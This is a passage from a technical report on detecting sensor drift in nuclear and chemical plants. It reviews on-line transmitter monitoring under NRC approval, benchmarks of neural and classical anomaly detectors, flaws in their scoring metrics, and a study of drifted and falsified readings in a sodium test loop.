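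The solution is to also use data from startup and shutdown, when the pressure passes through much of the range. The software groups the deviations into regions by percentage of span and tests each region. For the transmitter in the example, with three accurate neighbours, the deviation at 1,850 psi would be 6 psi, or 0.75% of an 800 psi span. A transmitter stuck at 2,250 psi could agree with its neighbours all year, but it would clearly disagree with them as soon as the pressure fell.

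Some shutdown limits are outside the plant's normal pressure range. The 2% error would be 3 psi at a high-pressure limit of 2,400 psi, but only if the error is linear. The NRC accepted a procedure for estimating the uncertainty in the unused part of the range. When the procedure can't give enough assurance, the transmitter stays on the old calibration schedule.

Comparing averages also misses slow response, the other symptom of oil loss. Engineers had listed 35 ways that three common types of transmitter can fail, and judged that drift monitoring could identify 31. The other four were thickened oil in each type and blocked oil passages in one type. Ordinary calibration doesn't test for these faults either. AMS adds noise analysis, which compares the small, fast fluctuations in a transmitter's signal with those of other transmitters on the same process. A slow transmitter doesn't register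 the fastest fluctuations, even when its average is correct.

### Approval and use

EPRI (2002), the electricity industry's research institute, reports that the NRC had already approved an earlier version of on-line monitoring in July 2000. That approval had little effect. According to a Department of Energy project summary, it carried 14 conditions, and the industry found a few of them too restrictive and costly for the method to be worth using.

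AMS submitted its own report in July 2020, and the NRC approved it in August 2021. The draft review has five conditions for a plant that applies:

- It must propose clear changes to its operating licence.
- It must attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show that another part of the signal path caused it.
- If it had stopped testing response times because it calibrated regularly, it must check whether that reasoning still holds.
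- It must explain how it will use backstop calibrations against shared drift.
- It must state whether it will use AMS's method of setting the alarm limits or another one.

The second condition handles fault isolation cautiously. A deviation may come from the electronics between the transmitter and the plant computer, but attributing it to the transmitter first means a technician will at least check the transmitter.

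Vogtle 1 and 2, in Georgia, were the first reactors to use the approved method, according to AMS. The company reports, on an undated page, that the NRC has approved its use at six reactor units and that operators have applied for 11 more. The NRC inspected the software in January 2025. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Analysis and Measurement Services* (2025) records no violations but notes, as a minor issue, that AMS had no written procedure for handling small software bugs.

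In *Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01*, Florida Power & Light (2025) asked to use the method at seven reactors in Florida, Wisconsin and New Hampshire. Under the proposed rules, the plant would analyse the data for each operating cycle and calibrate any flagged transmitter no later than the next refuelling outage. It would also have to calibrate any transmitter it had failed to monitor during a cycle, so a missing record would not count as evidence that the transmitter was healthy.

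Before the analysis, software cleans the data by removing or filtering spikes, gaps, saturated values and stuck values. Many of these probably come from the computer that stores the readings, and leaving them in would distort the average. But a stuck value can also come from the transmitter, and deleting it without checking the cause would then remove evidence of the fault.

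## Thirty anomaly detectors on simulated and real chemical plants

Comparing channels works in a nuclear plant because several transmitters measure the same pressure. Chemical plants measure most quantities only once, so a detector has to learn from past data how the instruments' readings vary together. PCA learns linear relations. Researchers have since proposed about 30 neural networks for the same task. A group based mainly at universities in Kaiserslautern and Munich has tested most of them, first on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and then on a small distillation plant in Straubing, Germany.

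### What the networks learn

The networks differ in what they learn from normal data and in how they calculate a score:

- Reconstruction methods apply an autoencoder to a window of readings and use its rebuilding error as the score.
- Forecasting methods use the gap between predicted and actual readings.
- Density methods, which most of the studies call generative, learn the probability distribution of normal data and give high scores to improbable windows. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) belong here, as do generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network imitates normal data while a second tries to spot the imitations.
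- One-class methods map normal windows into a small region, such as a sphere, and score a new window by its distance from the centre.

Hybrid methods combine several of these ideas.

An autoencoder with only linear layers retains the same directions as PCA, and its rebuilding error is SPE. Nonlinear layers let it learn curved relations too. With a linear rule, 5 K of coolant warming in the simulated reactor looked like a 0.4 K thermometer drift, and a network that had learned the true curve could avoid that false alarm. A network that reads a window of samples can also learn delays, such as the minutes a feed change takes to reach the bottom of a column. A large enough network can learn several operating regimes at once.

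The error of the best detectors on a standard image benchmark fell from 35% in 2017 to 1% in 2021, and Hartung, Franks and colleagues expected similar gains on plant data (*Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, 2023). But neural networks need a lot of training data, whereas classical methods use data mainly for testing (*Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, 2025).

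### The 2023 benchmark

Hartung and colleagues compared 26 trained networks and one untrained network on a version of the Tennessee Eastman data with 20 faults and 500 simulated runs of each. Every method had 24 hours of computing time. They reported F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of faulty samples that raise an alarm. AUPRC averages the precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

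All the scores were high, with the lowest F1 at 0.907. A GAN called BeatGAN came first overall, with an F1 of 0.970 and an AUPRC of 0.990, followed by two autoencoders with an F1 of 0.963 each. Reconstruction methods did best on average. The preprint ranks forecasting methods second and generative methods third, but the abstract of the published article reverses that order.

The untrained network came 11th of 27, with an F1 of 0.933. An autoencoder with small random weights produces nearly the same output for any input, so its error is probably close to the squared distance of the readings from a fixed point. That is about the simplest score in the thermometer example. It can do well here because most of the faults are large. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) plots data from the same plant, and most faulty samples appear in clusters away from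 the normal ones.

Hartung and colleagues give one average over all 20 faults, but we can still use it to estimate how often BeatGAN flagged faults 3, 9 and 15, which PCA hardly detects. BeatGAN's F1 of 0.970 requires a recall of at least 94%. Even if it caught every sample of the other 17 faults, it must also have raised alarms on at least 61% of the samples of these three. Either it detected something that PCA cannot, or its threshold was so low that normal samples raised many alarms too.

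They also tuned each method's settings on one part of the test data, which included labelled faults, and evaluated it on other parts. An engineer at a real plant seldom has labelled examples of future faults.

### Scores that reward constant, lucky or late alarms

Eight of the 27 methods, including the untrained network, had an F1 of exactly 0.9333. Methods with such different designs would hardly agree to four decimal places by chance, but they would agree if each got its best F1 by raising an alarm on every sample. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of samples that are faulty, so

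F1 = 2p/(1 + p).

An F1 of 0.9333 corresponds to p = 87.5%. In the standard test files, 800 of 960 samples (83%) are faulty, which gives an F1 of 0.909. Because the match is not exact, this explanation is a guess, but how the test data was split could account for the difference.

When most samples are faulty, a detector can have a high F1 and still raise many false alarms. In the standard files, a detector that caught every faulty sample but also alarmed on 31% of normal samples would score 0.97. With a sample every three minutes, that is about 150 false alarms a day. The benchmark also reports each method's best F1, with the threshold chosen after seeing which samples were faulty, which engineers can't do in a running plant.

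Point adjustment, a rule common in tests on other time series, inflates scores much more. If a detector raises an alarm anywhere within a faulty stretch, the rule counts the whole stretch as detected. A detector that alarms at random on 1% of samples would have an F1 of about 0.02 on a standard test file. With point adjustment, its F1 would rise to 0.999, because the 800 faulty samples would almost certainly contain at least one alarm. The rule also gives full credit to late alarms, so if a sensor drifts for 30 days and the detector first alarms on day 29, all 30 days count as detected.

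A more careful rule measures how much each stretch of alarms overlaps with a true fault, and deducts credit when one long stretch covers several faults. But if the credit depends only on the length of the overlap, an alarm during the first 10 hours of a 30-hour fault earns the same recall as one during the last 10, even though the earlier alarm would warn the operators 20 hours sooner.

The labels matter as much as the rule. *Supporting Information for Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes one simulated run as faulty throughout, although the pressure doesn't react until about sample 170. If the labels match that description, an alarm eight hours before anything went wrong would count as correct.

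### From the simulator to a distillation plant

Companies rarely publish their plant data, so for years the simulated plant was almost the only option. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first collection of real chemical process data for anomaly detection. It includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF and from several laboratory and pilot plants. They also checked whether the data were trivially easy or biased, which are common faults in such benchmarks. The BASF data come with much less information about the plant and its anomalies than the university data.

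The university distillation plant in Straubing has two columns and can process five tonnes a year. It records instrument readings every 30 seconds. The group ran it with water alone, with a mixture of butanol and water, and with a reacting mixture that yields fuel additives called OMEs.

In *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data*, Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues (2024) first tested 22 networks on the water runs. Fifteen had an F1 below 0.26. Nine trained networks ranked below an untrained one, and BeatGAN, which had ranked first on the simulator, ranked tenth. The best method was MTAD-GAT, a hybrid that had ranked near the bottom on the simulator. Its F1 was 0.911, and the second-best method's was 0.646.

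The larger study, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026), followed in June. It tested 26 neural networks and four classical methods, including PCA, on all three sets of runs and on the simulator, and scored them by overlap. The table adds the F1 of a detector that always alarms, calculated with the formula above from the share of faulty samples. For the simulator, that share comes from the standard test files.

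| Data | Faulty share of test samples | F1, always alarming | F1, average / best of 30 | AUPRC, average / best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | 83% | 0.91 | 0.859 / 0.911 | 0.906 / 0.961 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.538 / 0.624 | 0.376 / 0.445 |
| OME | 36% | 0.53 | 0.629 / 0.718 | 0.491 / 0.597 |
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.428 / 0.531 | 0.216 / 0.323 |

Average F1 fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the three real data sets, and average AUPRC fell from 0.906 to 0.361. The smaller share of faulty samples in the real data could by itself account for most of both drops. The F1 of a detector that always alarms falls from 0.91 to about 0.50, and a detector that scores samples at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of faulty samples. By that standard, the average method was better than chance only on the OME data. These reference values are rough, because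 the overlap rule deducts credit from one long alarm that covers several faults. Still, they suggest that the methods did poorly on the real plant and that their high scores on the simulator were not strong evidence of skill.

Hartung and colleagues attribute the fall to the real plant's gradual faults, control loops that partly hide them, and sensors that are 5 to 20 times noisier. All three explanations are plausible, and these conditions would also make sensor drift harder to detect, but the study doesn't test them separately. The plants also differ less than this explanation suggests. The simulated plant has feedback loops too, which hid the effect of fault 4 on the reactor's temperature, and its faults include a slow drift in reaction speed as well as sudden steps.

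Another possible cause is anomalous training data. In this study, 20% of the training samples for water and 24% of those for butanol were anomalous, compared with 4% for OME, where the scores were highest. A network trained on anomalous samples learns to treat them as normal.

MTAD-GAT had an F1 of only 0.478 on the water data, down from 0.911 on the same plant two years earlier. The data selection, tuning and scoring had all changed, so the cause isn't clear. Whatever the cause, a single published score is a poor guide to how a method will do on new data, even from the same plant.

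### Neural networks against four classical methods

Hartung and colleagues conclude that the neural networks consistently outperform the classical methods on real data, citing an average F1 of 0.624 for the best network and 0.562 for the best classical method. The 0.624 averages the highest network score on each of the three data sets, and those scores came from two different networks. The 0.562 is the average of a single classical method over all three. An engineer has to choose one method before seeing the faults, and the single network with the best average scored 0.590. That reduces the lead from 0.062 to 0.028, and this network was the best of 26 candidates, compared with four for the classical method.

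As a group, the classical methods had the highest average AUPRC on the real data, at 0.384, compared with 0.364 for the next-best family. The abstract published with the supporting information in February 2026 stated that simple methods such as PCA often matched or outperformed more complex models. The June abstract no longer includes that sentence.

No method was best on every dataset. The network with the best average F1 on the real data, a forecasting method, ranked 28th of 30 by F1 on the simulator and last by AUPRC on the OME data. Another network, GenAD, had the best AUPRC on the OME data but ranked 29th by F1. Reconstruction methods, the best family in 2023, now had the lowest average F1 on both the real plant and the simulator. Two weak networks, one of which was not tested in 2023, lowered that average.

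The OME data contain only three anomalous runs, the butanol data six and the water data eight, so the rankings are probably unstable.

### Sensor faults and slow faults in the plant data

Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues list the anomalies in the Straubing data in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*. Most are faults in the process or its controls, such as clogged pipes, overheating, unstable liquid levels, loss of cooling and pressure problems. The main sensor faults are in the level sensors, and the researchers caused some by loosening the sensors' pipes or changing a data adapter's settings. The water and OME runs also contain some faulty temperature sensors.

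None of the listed faults is a slow calibration drift. The researchers calibrated the instruments, watched for sensor drift and corrected it so that it wouldn't distort the data. This is good laboratory practice, but it removed the fault this report is about. Most runs also lasted only about ten hours, too short for a slow drift to show.

Some process faults develop slowly. To imitate overheating, for example, the researchers gradually raised the temperature of the heating oil by 10 K, until the liquid level at the bottom of the column fell too low. The process responds over 10 to 60 minutes, which is slow for a detector with a short window but hundreds to thousands of times faster than a month-long drift. The June study averages its scores over all types of anomaly, so it doesn't show whether any method did better on sensor faults or slow faults.

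The normal data also contain slow changes. A hand valve with no control loop sets the feed, so the feed rate wanders and the flow from the bottom of the column drifts with it. A detector has to ignore this drift but catch a similar one caused by a bad flow meter.

If a level sensor drifted slowly in the butanol runs, the control loop would hide the drift well. The loop adjusts the pump that empties the bottom of the column according to the level reading. In steady operation the pump has to remove liquid as fast as it arrives, whatever the sensor reads, so the loop settles at the same pump speed and the same reading as before, and only the true level changes. In the simulated reactor, the drifting thermometer disturbed the concentration and the coolant flow. In the butanol column the flows would stay the same, and the first clear sign of drift might be the column flooding or running dry.

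According to *Supplementary information for Steady-state time series data*, by Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues, anomalies that the researchers caused have a detailed label with three phases. In the first, the cause is present but has no visible effect yet; in the second, both are present; in the third, only the effect remains. A simpler yes-or-no label covers all three. Scoring with the simpler label penalises a detector for raising no alarm before there is anything to detect, and rewards it for a chance alarm in that phase. Scoring the phases separately would show how long each method takes to react, which matters more for a slow fault than the overlap between alarms and labels. Hartung and colleagues plan to add measures of detection delay to their software.

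### One model for several products

Many plants switch between products, and normal instrument readings differ for each. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether one autoencoder can work for all the products. They used a newer version of the Tennessee Eastman simulator in three modes, making products G and H in ratios of 50 to 50, 90 to 10 and 10 to 90. They trained one autoencoder on normal data from all three modes and three others on one mode each. They set every threshold to allow alarms on 5% of normal samples.

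The two approaches did about equally well on the standard faults. Islam and Carden also used records of the plant switching between modes to imitate a subtle attack that moves it away from its intended operation. The shared model missed the deviation in 77.8% of these scenarios, while the separate models caught it every time. The shared model learned such a wide range of normal readings that it also classified the in-between states as normal.

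The 77.8% figure equals seven in nine, so there may have been as few as nine scenarios. The plant also makes such transitions whenever operators deliberately change the product, and the separate models would presumably raise alarms then too.

The same blind spot matters for sensor drift. In the earlier example of a chiller with cool and warm modes, a drift of 0.4°F is 0.4σ under a model that uses one overall average and spread, but 2σ under a model of the cool mode alone, where the scatter is 0.2°F. A drift of 2°F would move the cool mode's readings into the warm mode's range, where a shared density model would miss it, but it would be a 10σ offset under the cool-mode model.

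Separate models help only if the software uses the right one for the plant's current mode. A drifting sensor can't affect that choice if the software reads the mode from the production schedule. But if it infers the mode from the sensor readings, a drift of 2°F could make it choose the warm-mode model, which would then not flag the drift. Something similar may have happened in Liu and Liu's air-conditioning test, where a drifting sensor interfered with the choice of model.

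### A simulated copy without the sensor faults

Because real faults are scarce, the group has also started to pair plant records with simulations. In *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (April 2026), Werner, Arweiler and colleagues simulated a second laboratory plant, a glass column that distils one batch at a time. They adjusted the model to a single experiment and report that it predicted the others well. They published paired real and simulated records for 115 of the 119 experiments.

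The simulation covers only 36 of the 71 confirmed anomalies. It can reproduce faults that amount to a changed setting, such as a wrong pressure or too little heat, but not added foaming agents or corrupted sensor data, including noise and drift. In those cases, Werner and colleagues simulated only the undisturbed part of the experiment. A network trained on the simulated half would therefore get no examples of sensor faults.

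For many instruments on this plant, an engineer could add the missing drift to the recorded data. The operators fixed the pressure, the heat supply and the reflux ratio in advance, so the thermometers along the column probably don't affect the controls. Adding a slowly growing offset to one thermometer's record should therefore give nearly the same data as real drift. The pressure sensor is different, because a controller responds to its reading.

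## Sensor drift written into the records of a sodium test loop

Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory, added drift to recorded data from a test loop that circulates molten sodium, the coolant in some reactor designs. The data has 143 channels of sensor readings and control signals. Blakely's October 2026 preprint is about attackers who falsify readings, but one of its nine disturbances is a slow sensor drift, and a detector receives the same readings whether an offset is falsified or comes from a worn-out instrument. Blakely also added seven of the nine disturbances to 53 channels of data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator.

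On both processes, the best detector flagged nearly every drifted sample at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day. This is strong evidence that a detector can catch a drift that stays within the sensor's usual range, but the result depends on how the drift was made.

### Eleven detectors and one alarm budget

Blakely compared 11 detectors in four families:

- The classical family has T², PCA reconstruction error, an isolation forest and a change-point detector, which scores how fast readings are changing.
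- The neural family has an autoencoder and a recurrent network that forecasts the next readings.
- The dependency family has two methods that learn which channels vary together.
- The causal family has three methods that estimate which channels influence which. Blakely left one of them out of the comparison below because it produced only about 11 distinct scores.

The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged, at the second of four severity levels.

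| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with dropouts, simulator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drift with dropouts, sodium loop | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Constant offset on related channels, sodium loop | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Earlier readings replayed, sodium loop | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even the low detection rates may be useful in practice. Each disturbance lasted an hour, or 120 samples. If a detector flags 10% of them, evenly spread, it raises 12 alarms in that hour, while a healthy sensor causes about one every eight hours, so an operator would notice. But the same 10% could come from flagging every sample in one disturbance out of ten and none in the other nine, which the operator would then miss.

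The figure for the causal detectors is the least certain, since leaving out one of the five repeat runs changes it by more than 0.06. These detectors also received at most 30 channels, because learning causal links among more would have taken too long. That is more than half of the simulator's channels but only a fifth of the loop's, and a detector can't flag a drifting sensor if it doesn't receive that sensor's readings.

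Before there were any results, Blakely (2026) predicted in the April 2026 slides *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that the main types of detector would miss small changes that add up, however well engineers tuned them. On the sodium loop, the prediction held up fairly well for the neural, dependency and causal detectors. The score of 1.00 came from the classical family, three of whose four members (T², PCA and the isolation forest) were added after the slides, which had planned for eight detectors.

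### How far and how fast the readings drifted

Blakely gave every channel an allowed range, based mostly on its past values. At the first severity level, the disturbance draws a value from a distribution fitted to the channel's own variation, so the value alone is hard to tell from a healthy reading. The second level uses a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the range. The third pushes values towards the ends of the range, and the fourth can go beyond them.

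A value can be inside a channel's admissible range and still be far from normal. For the simulator channel that Blakely uses as an example, the usual standard deviation σ is about 5% of the admissible range. The second level's standard deviation is therefore about 3.3σ, and more than half of its values lie over 2σ from the channel's average. More than four in five lie beyond 0.75σ, the size of the strongest drift in Windmann and colleagues' benchmark. The second level's standard deviation could be an even larger multiple of σ on the sodium loop, where rare transients may have widened a channel's range without adding much to its usual variation.

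The drift was also fast. Its rate was drawn from a bell-shaped curve whose upper end, at the second level, was the fastest change ever seen in that channel. For the chiller thermometer, read every five minutes with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring readings, that upper end would be about 1.2σ, the largest change between neighbouring readings in a month. If the curve starts at zero, a typical draw is half of that, or 0.6σ every five minutes, about 7,000 times faster than the 0.025σ a day in the earlier examples. At the slower rate, an hour of drift would move the reading by 0.001σ, and no detector could find it.

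The score of 1.00 suggests either that the offset became large almost at once or that the detector scored a long window together and flagged all of it. A score that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so the detector missed, on average, fewer than one of the 120 samples in an hour. If the drift had started at zero and grown slowly, more than one early sample should have looked normal.

A better comparison for a slow drift is an hour from late in the drift, when the offset is already present and hardly changes. The disturbance with a constant offset on related channels comes close to this, and the best classical detector flagged all of it too. But this disturbance had the same second-level size, so an engineer can't learn from either row what happens at half a σ.

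Blakely reports that average AUROC on the sodium loop rose from the mildest to the most severe drift level for nine of the 11 detectors and stayed flat for the other two.

### Whether the dropouts gave the drift away

The drift came with intermittent dropouts, which could have been easier to notice than the drift itself. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the disturbance, in which temperature, pressure and flow readings drifted exponentially and lost some data. The software filled gaps with the last value received, so a dropout became a short run of constant readings that ended in a jump, and a jump is much easier to catch than a drift.

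The earlier results fit this explanation. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.684 across four detectors for drift with dropouts. The change-point detector, which is good at finding jumps, did best, but it also included a CUSUM and so may have responded to the offset too. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 0.684 would mean catching less than 1% of drifted samples at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The October result for the classical detectors is far better, but the detectors, data and severity levels had all changed.

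The best classical detector still reached 1.00 on the constant offset, which had no dropouts, so the classical detectors didn't need dropouts at this severity. The neural detectors may have needed them, because their best figure was 0.10 for drift with dropouts and 0.02 for the constant offset.

### Why PCA might succeed where a network fails

Blakely's limits apply to each channel separately, so a drifted reading can stay within its own range and still disagree with its neighbours. The April slides also included planned limits on how channels relate, such as a rule that thermometers in the loop's sodium-purification section must agree to within 5°C. Without such a rule, a drift can break the usual correlations between channels, and PCA detects such breaks.

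Blakely doesn't explain why the neural networks did worse on the plant, but one possible reason is how the detectors combine channels. PCA, the autoencoder and the forecaster each compute an error for every channel, scale it by that channel's normal error, and average the 30 largest. If the 143 errors are independent and follow bell curves, one channel that is off by 3.3 times its normal error raises the average by only about 0.6 of the average's standard deviation. A test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate then catches fewer than 1% of the samples, or roughly 10% if three channels are off by that much.

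If another model's normal errors are a third as large, the same drift is ten times the normal error, and with three drifting channels the test catches essentially every sample. A model that predicts healthy readings more accurately can therefore catch a drift that another model misses. The autoencoder had to compress all the channels into four numbers, while PCA could keep as many directions as it needed to explain 95% of the variance. That may have left the autoencoder with larger errors on healthy data, though the calculation is too simple to prove it.

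This gap did not appear on the simulator, where all four families reached 1.00. Across all shared disturbances and severity levels, detectors that ranked higher on the simulator also tended to rank higher on the loop, but at the 0.1% budget about 22% of detector pairs ranked in the opposite order. At the second severity level alone, the agreement between the two rankings was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

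### Three conditions that a working plant would not offer

The detectors were trained on the whole undisturbed record, including the hours that Blakely later disturbed, and each disturbed hour was then compared with normal data from the same record. This isolates the effect of the disturbance, but no detector was tested on a new season or a repaired pump, so the test can't show the extra false alarms that a new season caused in the hand calculation. The false-alarm rate of three a day is probably optimistic, because it was measured on training data. This should have favoured the networks, which can memorise their training data more closely than PCA can, yet they did worse on the loop.

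Blakely also wrote the disturbances into the record after the fact, so the plant never reacted. The drifted thermometer's readings change, while every other instrument's stay as recorded. This is a fair imitation of drift in a sensor that no controller reads, but not in one inside a feedback loop, because the loop would shift the drift's effect onto other channels, as in the simulated reactor. Blakely notes that the simulator could have run with its controllers responding, but didn't.

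The plant was almost always steady. Blakely's software divided the record into 2,796 segments, labelled 96.4% of them steady state and 3.4% transient, and found no startups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. A single set of linear relations describes such a plant well. Blakely expects the ranking of the linear model and the network to reverse in a plant that often changes between operating regimes, because a network can learn several of them, but the data contain too few transitions to test this.

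### A detector that measures only change

The change-point detector scores each channel by a weighted sum of three quantities: the difference between consecutive readings (weight 0.5), the change in that difference (0.3) and the variance over a short moving window (0.2). A constant offset does not change any of these quantities.

Blakely's results with a constant offset confirm this. On the sodium loop, the detector's AUROC was 0.500 (chance) at all four severity levels. On the simulator, it was within 0.001 of chance at the first three levels but 0.445 at the fourth, which Blakely can't explain.

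A slow drift adds to each difference only the amount the sensor drifts between one reading and the next. At 0.025σ a day and one reading every 30 seconds, that is about 0.000009σ, so this detector would do no better than chance throughout the month, however large the offset became.

A stuck sensor scores worse than chance because all three quantities fall to zero. In another of Blakely's disturbances, which pins sensors at a fixed value far from normal, the AUROC was between 0.440 and 0.447. It probably stayed that high because the detector averages the 30 highest channel scores, most of which would come from healthy channels that kept varying as usual.

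The detector can make this mistake even when the sensor's reading isn't completely frozen. In the earlier study, Blakely and colleagues rounded readings, so that 23.47291°C became 23.5°C, and added random noise. The rounded readings appeared to vary less than the originals, and the change-point detector again scored below chance.

Detectors that measure the level identified the pinned sensors well, with AUROCs of 1.0000 for PCA, 0.9918 for T² and 0.9652 for the autoencoder. But those sensors were far from their normal values.

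An engineer can catch a sensor stuck at an ordinary value by adding a lower limit to each channel's variance, so that a reading that varies too little also raises an alarm. The check has to run on each channel separately, because an average of the 30 highest scores leaves out channels with low variance. It would also flag some accurate low-resolution instruments.

### The limit alarm and the replayed record

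Blakely also tested the simplest safeguard, an alarm that sounds when a reading leaves its admissible range. It raised no false alarms. On the pinned sensors, it caught no samples at the first two severity levels, 67% at the third and 83% at the fourth. Across the eight disturbances that affect a channel with limits, its median detection rate was zero at the first three levels and 11% at the fourth.

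No detector of any family caught the replayed readings on either process. In this disturbance, an earlier stretch of genuine sensor data replaces the live readings, so neither the level nor the noise is unusual. While the plant is steady, the old readings may also be close to the true ones, and acting on them would do little harm. They become dangerous when the sodium heats up or the flow falls, because the replayed channels keep showing the earlier, normal values.
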